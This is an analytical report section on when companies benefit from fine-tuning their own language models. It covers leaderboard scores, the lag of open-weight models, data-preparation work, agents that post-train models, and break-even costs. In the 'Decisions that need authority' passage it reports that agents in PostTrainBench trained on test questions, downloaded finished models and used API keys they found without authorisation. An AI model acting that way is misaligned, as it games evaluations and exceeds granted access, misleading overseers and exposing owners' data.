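| GLM 5.3 | 14.6% | 93.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | 93.5% |

The leaderboard doesn't include Thomson, Tenet or Harvey's trained GLM models, so it can't show whether they are still competitive. Their published scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's, because they come from other versions of the test and other graders. Kimi K3, for example, met 93.5% of the criteria on the leaderboard but only 83.7% when Chen and colleagues tested it. Vals AI's latest version drops 17 criteria that no model could meet, uses an improved harness and averages the verdicts of two graders. Thomson's 85.7% might have been several points higher or lower under these conditions.

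Comparisons within the leaderboard are safer. Gemini 4 Argon completed about twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, the model from which Harvey trained Tenet. The difference is 14 points (95% interval roughly 4 to 24), so Tenet would have to score about 14 points higher than Kimi K3 on this version to match Gemini. Harvey reported a 9-point gain on an earlier version, but the gain on this one could be larger or smaller.

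Newer general models don't all do well on this test. GPT-6 Astra completed 7.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 9.2%, both below Kimi K3's score. A specialised model could therefore fall behind one API provider's new model but stay ahead of another's for much longer. The leaderboard leaves out Anthropic's Fable models. A law firm would have to test the particular model it might rent.

### Retraining on each better base model

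Specialist vendors can respond that when a better open-weight model appears, they can repeat their training on it. Sequoia's *Own Your Intelligence* says that training open models "used to be a treadmill", because the next leading general model could erase months of work. It argues that this has changed now that companies can start close to the best models. Sequoia has a stake in this, since it invests in companies that train their own models. A better starting point leaves each round of training with a smaller gap to close, but it doesn't stop general models from improving.

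C3 AI has the best evidence that a company can successfully repeat its training on another base model. Delgoshaie and colleagues applied the same continued pre-training method to five successive base models. Each time the base model was better on a general test, the trained model was better at C3 AI's own work, with no other change to the method.

Continued pre-training had a limit, though. When the base model scored about 99% on the general test, the model trained from it scored 75% on C3 AI's work. Delgoshaie and colleagues describe this as a 25-point gap that persisted as base models improved, until they added reinforcement learning. The gap is hard to interpret because the two scores come from different tests. Reinforcement learning also seems to have only narrowed the gap, since Narwhal's score on the coding test rose by just 6–8 points.

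Narwhal clearly improved, but its lead over general models could have grown or shrunk. The developers don't report how the general models available at the time of each generation did on the same work.

A company that retrains can reuse its data, tests and grading rubrics. It can't simply transfer the old model's parameter changes to a different new model, so it has to repeat the training and check the result for forgetting. Chen and colleagues took three months to get from their first experiments with Qwen3.5 to the finished Thomson, including three weeks for the final training run, and they expect later rounds to be much faster. They also used parts of their method on several base models. They suggest that a company could instead train each new model from its own previous one, but they don't know whether the improvements would add up or errors would accumulate until the company had to start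 again from a fresh open-weight model.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Retraining can only start from the open-weight models available at the time. Researchers usually measure their lag by asking how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, does this for 17 tests, usually at every 5% step in the score. Epoch AI uses its general index and some single tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, has measured the lag in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. Their estimates, in months, are:

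| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Nine public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Eight private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI | August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 |
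| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 |

The latest estimate for general ability is Epoch AI's four months, but the more recent estimates for particular skills are mostly longer. It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month between October 2025 and May 2026, and the LessWrong post finds that the lag has grown since January 2025. In cyber skills, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Chen and colleagues cite AISI's analysis as evidence that open-weight models are catching up in general, although it covers only cyber skills.

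The longer lag on private tests matters most here, because developers can't train their models on a company's own work either. The LessWrong post suggests that developers of open-weight models train on public test questions, or on very similar tasks, which makes their models look better than they are. It also suggests that the lag on real work may be even longer. But some of the measured lag may come from third-party hosts running the open-weight models badly. Fine-tuning may also remove part of the lag, because it trains the model on the company's tasks.

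A lag in months also doesn't indicate how large the next improvement will be. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Similarly, Cursor's Composer 2.5 came within about a point of GPT-5.5 on Cursor's own test in May, a month after GPT-5.5 came out. By mid-June, customers could use Fable 5, which scored almost 10 points higher.

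### How much training has to add

These delays can be combined into a rough condition for staying ahead. Suppose training is worth G months of general progress, and the base model is L months behind the best closed model when it comes out. The company finishes its own model T months after that. Its lead at launch is then:

lead at launch = G − L − T

For Thomson, the researchers' own figures give 7 − 3 − 6 = −2, the two-month deficit described above. The six months run from Qwen3.5's release in February 2026 to Thomson's in August. If general models keep improving at the same rate, the lead falls by one month every month until the company releases its next model, R months later. To stay ahead the whole time, it needs:

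G > L + T + R

If the lag is four months, the work takes three months and a new version comes out every four months, the gain from training has to exceed 11 months of general progress. With the lag of eight to ten months found on private tests, it has to exceed 15 to 17 months. A seven-month gain isn't enough in either case, even if the company could repeat it with each version. Working faster helps, but even a four-month lag offsets more than half of that gain.

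The condition is harder to apply to narrow tasks, because general models don't improve at everything at the same speed. They may get much better at programming without learning C3 AI's closed-source language, so the gain from fine-tuning on that language could equal years of general progress. A lead from training on public legal tasks probably won't last as long, since API providers can train on similar tasks.

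The best scores on Epoch AI's furniture test, which requires a model to understand photographs, rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. A model that an insurer trained on photographs of damaged cars might therefore lose its lead over general models sooner than the insurer expects. The insurer should keep some photographs out of training and test each new general model on them, with a good prompt and some labelled examples, before it pays for another round of training.

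## Why is company data hard to train on, and can the work be automated?

Before a company can train a model on its records, someone has to find them, get permission to use them, work out what they mean and decide what the model should learn. AI agents can now do much of the technical work, including the training, but someone with authority in the company still has to decide who may use a record and what counts as a good answer.

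Suppose our insurer wants to train a model on its closed claims to recommend what to pay on new ones. Kardos-Nyheim lists the steps Thomson Reuters took with its archive: finding the content, checking rights, selecting, cleaning and structuring it, removing duplicates, and deciding on a mixture. Thomson Reuters had an unusually good start, with an archive already organised for sale and thousands of subject experts, including about 1,500 attorney-editors. The insurer has more work to do, probably with fewer qualified people.

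### Finding the records and getting permission

Kardos-Nyheim calls finding the content "a substantial exercise in itself", even at a publisher. The insurer's claims could be spread across its current system, an older one from a firm it bought, shared folders and staff email. An agent can search every system it has access to, but someone has to tell it about any others, and perhaps only a few long-serving employees remember that the oldest claims are with a storage company.

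A single claim file can also contain material with different owners, such as a customer's medical report, an outside engineer's assessment and a lawyer's advice. The engineer's contract may let the insurer use the assessment only for that claim. The head of claims can approve the use of adjusters' notes, but the legal department has to decide about the lawyer's advice, and a privacy officer about the medical report. Mistakes are hard to undo once a model has been trained on a record. Chen and colleagues describe a catalogue that links each of Thomson Reuters' models to the datasets and processing steps behind it. With a similar catalogue, the insurer could find out which models had trained on a forbidden record, but it would still have to retrain them.

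Getting permission takes longer when data is spread across many systems, because each system may have its own owner. If eight owners each have an 80% chance of approving a request within a month, and they decide independently, the insurer has only a 17% chance of getting all eight approvals in that month (0.8⁸). These numbers are invented, but each additional approval the insurer needs lowers the chance of getting them all in time.

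There is some evidence that large companies are slow to adopt fine-tuning. In a 2024 interview with Asplund, *Kyle Corbitt, CEO of OpenPipe, on the future of fine-tuning LLMs*, the founder of the fine-tuning startup said that large companies were adopting it much more slowly than startups because, despite enthusiasm in the boardroom, they were still discussing internal policies and looking for uses. He added that the product teams who bought from OpenPipe wanted to avoid waiting for their own data science departments. This is one seller's impression from two years ago, and a company that is still looking for a use may have no strong reason to fine-tune. For companies that do have a reason, each month spent on approvals shortens any lead over general models by a month.

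### Matching records from different systems

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) draws on a study of companies in six industries that are building AI agents to query their data. It describes data spread over different kinds of database, with duplicates, inconsistencies and important facts recorded only within longer text. The insurer might identify a customer by number in its claims system, by name and address in its payments system and by email address in its letters. A customer who moves house can then look like two people, and a father and son with the same name can look like one. If software matches a claim to the wrong payment, the model trains on that pair as if it were correct.

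Local naming causes similar trouble. *RUBICON* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to query company data, gives the example of MIT's data warehouse, where buildings have numbers instead of names. A question that uses a building's name will find nothing unless someone supplies a list matching names to numbers. The paper also argues against converting every source into text and asking a language model to combine the results, because this uses many tokens and is likely to be inaccurate.

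Software can suggest matches and flag the doubtful ones, but when two systems hold different values, someone in the business has to decide which to use. For example, the finance department's figure for a claim may include legal costs while the claims department's figure leaves them out. Both are correct, so the insurer has to choose which one the model should predict.

### Removing duplicates and old versions

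Near-copies take more thought than exact copies, which software can easily remove. If the insurer sent the same standard letter to 100,000 customers with only the names changed, a model trained on all of them may learn that letter very well and little else.

Chen and colleagues point out that a document's validity can depend on the question. A policy wording from 2019 is still the right one for an accident in 2019, even though it is out of date for a new accident. The insurer should therefore keep old wordings and record when each one applied. An agent can read most of those dates from the documents, but if two branches used different wordings at the same time, the person responsible for policy wordings has to say which was in force.

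### Recovering rules nobody wrote down

Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, which is usually important in a commercial agreement but rarely matters in a non-disclosure agreement. A model trained only on legal doctrine would flag it as urgent in both and waste the lawyer's time. Thomson Reuters wanted to capture the judgement behind its articles, such as the arguments an editor considered and rejected, but editors almost never write this down.

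The insurer has the same problem with its claims. After a big storm, managers might have told adjusters to pay small doubtful claims without investigating, because investigating would have cost more than the claims. The files record the payments but not the instruction, so a model trained on them would learn to pay doubtful claims. An agent might notice that approvals jumped that month, but it would still have to ask someone who was there why, and the head of claims would have to decide whether the model should do the same after the next storm.

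### Choosing the mixture

Thomson Reuters selected documents by their measured effect on the model rather than by how relevant they looked. To measure that effect, Chen and colleagues trained small open-weight models (8 billion parameters) on different selections and compared the scores, working with DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data. They used public documents in place of Thomson Reuters' own, so much of the design work needed no access to private records. This makes it easier to automate or to hand to an outsider.

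Many tests were too noisy to guide the choice of training documents. The researchers scored twelve saved versions of a model from different points in its training to see whether the score on each task rose as the model saw more text. Fewer than a third of the tasks they checked had a rank correlation above 0.7 between the score and the amount of text. A test that can't detect the effect of trillions of extra tokens is unlikely to detect the effect of choosing better documents. An insurer that relies on one small test could easily end up choosing its training records by chance.

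The general text in the mixture also matters. When the researchers replaced public general text with DatologyAI's selection, coding scores rose by an average of 5.4 points, and the score on a test of reading medical abstracts rose by 7.2. For later training stages, they used software that tries a mixture, measures the result and uses it to pick the next one. This automates the search, but someone must first decide what to maximise. The insurer, for example, would have to decide how many points on car claims it would give up for one point on flood claims.

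Thomson Reuters says it has used less than 10% of its content so far, but this is weak evidence that the rest is hard to prepare. Chen and colleagues also limited this stage to about 1% of the available text to keep its cost down, so they would have left out most of the collection even if all of it had been clean.

### Defining a correct answer

C3 AI found that defining a correct answer was the hardest part of the reinforcement learning for Narwhal, and that it mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Delgoshaie and colleagues report that the clearest rubrics produced the largest gains. Vaguer criteria made the grading model's scores too inconsistent for Narwhal to learn from. These results are for programming questions, where a rubric can at least include checks that the syntax is right and the functions exist.

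Legal questions are harder. Senior lawyers worked full time for months on rubrics for Thomson Reuters' most difficult research tasks. In Kardos-Nyheim's example, a good answer has fifteen necessary parts, while an answer that only looks good has nine.

Experts also disagree with each other. Kardos-Nyheim cites the LEXam study, in which three legal experts scored the same answers out of ten and the mean absolute deviation was nearly two points. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.49:

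kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two experts' scores ÷ average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these experts' squared disagreement was about half what chance would produce. A model trained on all their scores would learn an average that none of the experts agrees with.

To reduce this disagreement, Chen and colleagues recommend that experts first label five to ten difficult examples separately, then discuss their differences and rewrite the instructions. The experts then label the remaining examples alone and review only those they disagree on, with a neutral expert to settle deadlocks. Labelling separately keeps experts from agreeing only because a colleague is persuasive. Language models can help by drafting the instructions and checking them for common faults such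 as ambiguous definitions. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found at least one such fault in 77% of the guidelines it examined.

More basically, the insurer has to decide whether the correct payment is what the adjuster paid, what the policy required or what a court would have ordered. These amounts differ whenever a customer accepted too little. The head of claims has to make this decision, probably with the compliance department, because no analysis of the claims archive can show which definition to use.

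### Building a test

The insurer then needs to test the model on claims it has never seen. Chen and colleagues removed any training document that shared a sequence of 13 words with a test question. They did this before a language model rewrote documents for training, because the check would have missed a rewritten copy.

That check wouldn't be enough for the insurer. An adjuster's note, a lawyer's letter and a payment record may all reveal the same settlement in different words. The insurer should keep whole claims out of training, preferably the most recent ones, because the model will be used on later claims. Software can make this split once it has matched the records correctly. A manager has to decide what score is good enough to use the model, and which mistakes would rule it out regardless of its score.

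### Agents that train models

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can post-train models on their own. The agent gets a small pre-trained model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test. It can use any data and method, but according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, it gets no starter code or human help. The final score is a weighted average over four models and seven tests.

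The models score 7.5% before any post-training. In March 2026, the best agent raised this to 23.2%, while the versions post-trained by the models' own makers scored 51.1%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and 39.0% for a new system built on GLM-5.2. In eight months, the best agent went from achieving about 36% of the makers' improvement to about 72%. General models newer than those tested are already available.

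These are some of the November scores, averaged over the four models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Models' makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School maths | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Health conversations | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Competition maths | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Open-ended requests | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |

The agents beat the makers at function calling, in which a model must call software tools in exactly the right form. This is the test most like a narrow company task, because there is one format to learn and software can check the answers. The agents did much worse on open-ended requests, where quality is harder to define. That fits C3 AI's experience, but the difficulty of defining quality isn't the whole explanation, because the agents also did badly at competition maths, where every answer is a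 number. The makers had far more time and computing power, which probably matters more for difficult subjects.

*TrainExplorer* also shows how to automate some of a data scientist's judgement. TrainExplorer chooses candidate methods from a library of more than 300 research papers, whereas ordinary agents tend to pick a familiar method and keep adjusting it. It then changes one part of the process at a time to find out which changes help. The same GLM-5.2 model scored only 31.7% in Claude Code, a general-purpose harness.

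Agents can learn this work from examples too. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 324 sessions in which leading models had successfully trained other models, and fine-tuned an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters on them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, about the same as GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in the same setup. The researchers first had to filter the logs, because even leading models made basic mistakes. Some trained repeatedly on tiny datasets without fixing a setting that stopped the model from ending its answers, and others tried one method after another without checking what the model got wrong.

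The results are much less informative about the earlier steps. PostTrainBench gives the agent a finished test, so someone else has already defined a correct answer. Gao and colleagues also downloaded suitable datasets in advance. When they built practice tasks from published research, they dropped those that a grading model judged inconsistently. This was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded the kind of task that C3 AI had the most trouble with. Although researchers had documented and published nearly all of the data for others to use, the automated process turned only 281 of 547 candidates into usable tasks.

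### Agents on company databases

Tests of agents that answer questions from databases come closer to the matching problem. For each of the 547 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, which uses databases from real business software, an agent has to write a query in SQL, a database language, that returns the right result. QUVI, an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, reached 94.15% by February 2026, according to *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026). *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) lists 96.7% as the leading score in May.

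Along with the raw tables, QUVI uses a semantic layer, a file that describes each table, defines measures and shows which tables join. For the insurer, the file would define "amount paid" and show how to connect a claim to a payment. An agent could draft much of it from column names and old reports, but the departments would still have to agree on the definitions. QUVI's high scores therefore come after some of the hardest work on fragmented data has been done.

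Performance can also fall sharply on other databases. Three systems that scored 63–73% on Spider 2.0-Snow scored 27–37% on the DevRev test, whose tables contain nested data. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two tests use different measures and the three systems weren't the leading ones.

The answer keys can also be wrong or incomplete. Spider 2.0 began with one correct query per question, but *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that many questions have several valid queries with different results. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) used an agent to find likely mistakes in the answers, then had people check its reports. In one case, the benchmark's maintainers had introduced another error when they updated a question. If specialists working in public have this much trouble with correct answers, an insurer should expect some trouble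 with its own test.

Real company databases are probably harder still. According to *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), these databases are too sensitive to release, so public tests use simpler data in which a business event fits in one table. *Argo-Bench* uses an imitation company with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. Agents have to act on what they find, for example by banning fraudulent accounts or issuing back pay, and the grader scores the consequences. An insurer could test a data-cleaning agent similarly, by inserting known errors into a copy of its records and counting how many the agent repairs.

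### Synthetic data, rubrics and logs

A company can have a model rewrite messy records, as Thomson Reuters did, or avoid client records altogether, as Harvey did. In one example, Thomson Reuters' pipeline turned a court opinion full of page numbers and long citations into a case study with questions and answers. Rewriting makes good material easier to learn from, but it can't supply facts that are missing from the original, and the rewriting model may invent facts. Chen and colleagues had people evaluate the rewriting models but didn't use this review to select individual documents. They list reducing hallucinations in synthetic data as future work.

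Models can write grading criteria as well. OpenPipe's software took real requests from a customer's product, worked out what a good response to each would need, and rewrote the recorded answer until it met those criteria. Corbitt said this made a huge difference to quality. The method works best when the original request already contains the rules. If the insurer's staff never included the storm policy in their requests, a model that reads those requests can't add it to the criteria.

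Logs are the easiest data to collect, because they come from one system in one format. Corbitt claimed, without giving measurements, that a company could get about 80% of the possible benefit of fine-tuning just by recording its requests and training on them. The actual benefit depends on what the logs contain. If they contain only a general model's answers, the new model learns to copy that model at lower cost and gains little private knowledge. The adjusters' corrections to those answers are more valuable, because they show where the general model was wrong about this insurer's work.

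### Decisions that need authority

As agents improve, they will take over more of the technical steps, such as converting formats, finding duplicates, suggesting matches and running training experiments. They can also make the human decisions easier, for example by finding the clause in the engineer's contract or listing the claims on which two adjusters disagree. But the legal department still has to accept the risk of using the engineer's reports.

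One decision can cover many records, so this limits automation less than it might seem. The insurer could approve the use of all closed car claims once software has removed names and medical details, and an agent could then apply that rule to a million files. The number of decisions depends mainly on how many owners, contracts and exceptions there are. A company with clear ownership of its data could automate nearly all the work, while one with eight departments that disagree might wait months for a dataset that an agent could prepare in a day. An outside vendor doesn't have the authority to settle these disagreements either.

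Companies also need access controls, because agents don't reliably respect permissions. *PostTrainBench* reports that agents sometimes trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used API keys they had found to generate data without authorisation. An agent preparing the insurer's archive might similarly find a password for the legal department's files and use it. The resulting model could score very well, so the insurer might not notice the unauthorised access.

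### Using clean data without training

An agent that can match the insurer's systems, find the right policy wording and recognise an unusual claim may also be able to handle new claims. The insurer could then give a general model the cleaned records and skip the training. QUVI similarly used a general model with a good description of the data. The difficulty of preparing data is therefore a poor argument for training, because the preparation also helps general models.

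However, preparing old claims is easier than deciding new ones. The agent can see how each old claim ended and discard any it finds confusing, while the insurer has to decide every new claim. Suppose an agent reads a claim correctly 80% of the time, and the insurer runs it three times on each old file and keeps only the files where all three readings agree. If errors are independent, all three readings are correct 51% of the time (0.8³) and all three are wrong in the same way at most 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The insurer loses about half its archive, but at least 98% of what remains is correct.

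Errors often aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands a claim code will misread it the same way every time, so the training data will look consistent. An adjuster would probably catch this by checking a small sample, which costs far less than checking the whole archive.

For now, general models are far from reliable when they work directly in business files. The best model listed on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page for GDP.xlsx, a test of professional work in spreadsheets, is Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 38.3%. Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits when models appear to need more of it. For a time, agents may be able to prepare an archive well enough for training but not yet be reliable enough to trust with each new case.

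## What does a fine-tuned model cost, and when does it pay?

Computing is often the cheapest part of a fine-tuning project. It can cost less than $100 for a small job, and the final run for Thomson cost less than $450,000 out of a $40 million programme. Most of the money goes to people and, later, to running and updating the model. If lower running costs are the only benefit, a company may need millions of tasks a year to earn the money back, and it may never do so if a cheap general model is good enough.

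### Where Thomson's $40 million went

The final training run for the large Thomson model cost under $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole programme, according to Chen and colleagues. The Global Legal Post's *Thomson Reuters launches first proprietary LLM to take on legal AI startups* misleadingly describes the $40 million as the cost of training the model. Chen and colleagues say it also covers staff, legal experts and outside partners, and that most of it went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse.

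The final run took 87,842 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on Nvidia's B200 chips, which implies a price of about $5 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning used 57% of the hours, continued pre-training 41% and preference training about 1%. The reinforcement learning hours include 32 chips that only ran the models grading Thomson's attempts. A smaller Thomson with 35 billion parameters took 35,207 GPU-hours, according to Thomson Reuters' *Thomson-1.0-Small*. At the same price, that is about $180,000.

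Experiments add to this, but probably not enough to explain the total. The team never had more than 368 chips, and running all of them nonstop for the three months it took to develop this version would have cost about $4 million.

Staff were probably a much larger cost. Lorica reports a core team of roughly 30 scientists and engineers and a two-year effort. Costbench, a price-tracking site, lists salaries of $150,000–$250,000 for the people a fine-tuning project needs. At the top of that range, the team's salaries would have cost about $15 million over two years. Thomson Reuters also paid senior lawyers to write rubrics.

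Testing is another repeated expense, since developers have to check for forgetting after every stage. Chen and colleagues reduced this expense by using only 10–15% of their general test questions during development and running the full tests at the end.

Another company might have to pay for things Thomson Reuters already owned, such as its archive. Some of the team came from Safe Sign, an AI startup that Thomson Reuters bought in 2024, and Chen and colleagues don't list the purchase price among the costs.

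### What Thomson Reuters got for the money

Joel Hron told Lorica that the Thomson model handles only about 5–10% of inference (the computing done when a model is in use) in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI product for professionals. Thomson is used mainly to answer the same questions about large collections of documents. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones handle the rest of the inference, so Thomson Reuters still pays API providers for most of its model use.

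Recovering $40 million from that share alone would be hard, as a rough calculation shows. If the programme had to pay for itself over two years, and Thomson cost 90% less per task than the model it replaced, Thomson would have to replace about $22 million of API use a year. If that were 5–10% of CoCounsel's model use, and other tasks cost about the same, CoCounsel's full model bill without Thomson would be $220–440 million a year. Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson* says that CoCounsel has more than a million users, so the bill would be up to $440 per user a year. That is possible but seems high, especially as filling in tables is probably cheaper than most of CoCounsel's other work.

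Thomson Reuters may still have made a good investment. It plans to use Thomson models more widely, and *Why we built Thomson* also gives control over performance, deployment and client data as reasons for owning a model. The next version should cost much less because the company already has the team, tests and software. When deciding whether to build it, Thomson Reuters should count only the money it has yet to spend, while a company starting from nothing has to count the cost of the whole programme.

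### Other projects

Harvey trained Tenet on about 150 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips over two months. If the chips ran day and night, they used about 220,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as Thomson's final run. At $5 per GPU-hour, the computing would have cost about $1.1 million, though the hourly rate for B300s may well be higher. Harvey also paid for expert data, which it calls a crucial component, but doesn't say how much.

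Training Tenet took this much computing even though Harvey used LoRA, because LoRA doesn't reduce the number of attempts a model has to make in reinforcement learning. Harvey ran more than 10,000 attempts in each pass through the training tasks, and a single attempt could use hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 300,000 tokens each, one pass would generate or process about 3 billion tokens.

Companies can also rent most of what they need. Amazon's Nova Forge, the service Reddit used, provides models at different stages of training and the infrastructure to train them further. CNBC reported in December 2025 that the service cost $100,000 a year. A customer still has to supply the data, the tests and people who understand them.

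Ordinary LoRA training on examples is far cheaper. In April 2026, Together AI, a cloud company, charged $0.48 per million tokens for models of up to 16 billion parameters, according to the product directory Wyse. Prices elsewhere are similar. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that from July, Thinking Machines would charge $0.44 per million tokens to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

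Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* explains how to calculate the bill:

tokens billed = passes × training tokens + evaluations × validation tokens

Suppose the insurer has 20,000 old claims of 2,000 tokens each. Three training passes use 120 million tokens, and ten evaluations on a separate million tokens add 10 million. The bill for all 130 million tokens is about $62.

Preparing the data would cost much more than the training. If an adjuster paid $60 an hour spent two minutes checking each claim, the checking would cost $40,000, more than 600 times as much. Keeping the model online is expensive too. Costbench lists hosting on Together AI at $4,700 a month, so within ten hours the insurer would have spent more on hosting than on training.

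### The break-even volume

A company can estimate how many tasks a year a specialised model needs to handle before it is worth building. Doing N tasks with a general model costs N × g, where g is the cost per task. The specialised model costs s per task, plus yearly upkeep M, plus the building cost F spread over its useful life of L years. If its answers are better, each task also brings extra value v. The two options come out equal when:

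N = (F/L + M) / (g − s + v)

As an illustration, suppose the insurer spends $1 million to build a model that lasts a year, and $500,000 a year on upkeep, enough for two or three engineers at the salaries Costbench lists. A task costs $0.50 with the general model and $0.05 with its own. These numbers are invented:

| Case | Break-even volume (tasks a year) |
|---|---|
| The model lasts a year and is no better | 3.33 million |
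| The model lasts only six months | 5.56 million |
| The model lasts a year and better answers are worth $0.20 per task | 2.31 million |

Travelers handles about 1.5 million claims a year. An insurer that size would have to use its model more than twice per claim to break even in the first case. That is realistic if the model also reads photographs and letters, but most insurers are much smaller.

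The break-even volume depends heavily on what the company includes in F. With the same saving of $0.45 per task, a one-year life and no upkeep, a model that cost as much as Thomson's final training run would break even at 1 million tasks. Including the whole $40 million raises this to 89 million. A vendor who quotes only the cost of the training run can therefore make a losing project look worthwhile.

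### The useful life of a model

L depends on why the company trained the model. If the goal was better quality than general models offer, the lead often lasts only months. A model trained only to save money stays useful until something cheaper can do the same job.

The provider of a rented platform can also retire the model. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* reports that Microsoft's Azure guarantees its generally available model versions for at least 12 months and may give only 60 days' notice before retiring one. If the insurer takes four months to fine-tune a newly released model, it may get only eight months of use. In the example, that raises the break-even volume to 4.4 million tasks.

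OpenAI charges $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, an older reasoning model, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. Many companies can afford that, but by January 2027 no customer will be able to start new training jobs, tianpan.co reports, and existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. A company that trains an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely.

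Frequent retraining is less of a problem if later versions are cheap. Suppose the insurer spends $1 million on its first model and $300,000 on a new version every six months, reusing its data and tests. Over two years it spends $1.9 million on building and needs about 3.2 million tasks a year to break even. It would need slightly more if it built a new $1 million model every year, and 5.56 million if each six-month version cost the full $1 million.

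### Cheaper general models

API prices have fallen quickly for some models in 2026. GPT-6 Sol came out in September at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). In November, token prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, were 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026).

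If the general model's cost in the example fell from $0.50 to $0.25 per task, the break-even volume would more than double, to 7.5 million tasks. If the cost fell halfway through the year, the insurer would need 4.6 million tasks that year to break even. Open-weight models also get cheaper to run, but this helps the insurer much less because its own cost is only $0.05 per task.

Prices don't always fall. Franzen's list shows the price of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash doubling in January 2027. These changes also cover only a few months, so they are a poor basis for predicting prices several years ahead.

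The choice of general model matters even more than price cuts. Suppose each task has 50,000 input tokens, for the claim file and policy, and 2,500 output tokens. The table shows what general models would charge for it and how many tasks the insurer's model would need to break even, with the other numbers as in the first case. The GPT-6.2 prices are from November 2026 and the others from September:

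| General model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per task | Break-even volume (tasks a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.50 | 3.33 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.125 | 20 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash from January 2027 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.094 | 34 million |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $0.081 | 48 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash until December 2026 | $0.75 / $3.75 | $0.047 | never |
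| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.006 | never |

This comparison assumes that every model does the task equally well and uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. Evidence about the quality of the cheapest models conflicts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Luna can match GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own test of factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) says the only independent measurement at launch found no general improvement in capability and a decline for Luna. The insurer should test several of the cheapest models on its own claims before it compares its model with Astra, because it may not need Astra in the first place.

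Providers also charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and can reuse. Astra's cached rate is $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal rate. If 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens are claims rules that don't change between tasks, caching lowers the cost per task from $0.50 to about $0.20. The break-even volume then rises to about 10 million tasks, assuming the insurer's own cost stays at $0.05. Caching now provides much of the saving that companies used to get by training a model to work without long instructions.

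### Idle servers

API customers pay only for the tokens they use, while a company that rents its own server also pays when nobody is using it. Its cost per task is:

s = hourly rent / (tasks per hour at full capacity × share of capacity used)

Wyse lists one H100 chip with 80 GB of memory at $3.99 an hour. A model the size of Thomson, with 397 billion parameters, takes up about 400 GB even at one byte per parameter, so it realistically needs a server with eight of these chips. That costs about $32 an hour, or $280,000 a year.

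If the server can handle 1,000 claims an hour and is always busy, each claim costs about three cents. But if adjusters send it work only during a 40-hour week, it is idle three-quarters of the time and each claim costs 13 cents, slightly more than with GPT-6.2 Sol. At 10% of capacity, each claim costs 32 cents. The insurer can lower the cost by running less urgent work at night or switching the server off when it is idle. It can also train a smaller model that fits on one chip, which is one reason small models suit narrow tasks.

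### Savings from a smaller model

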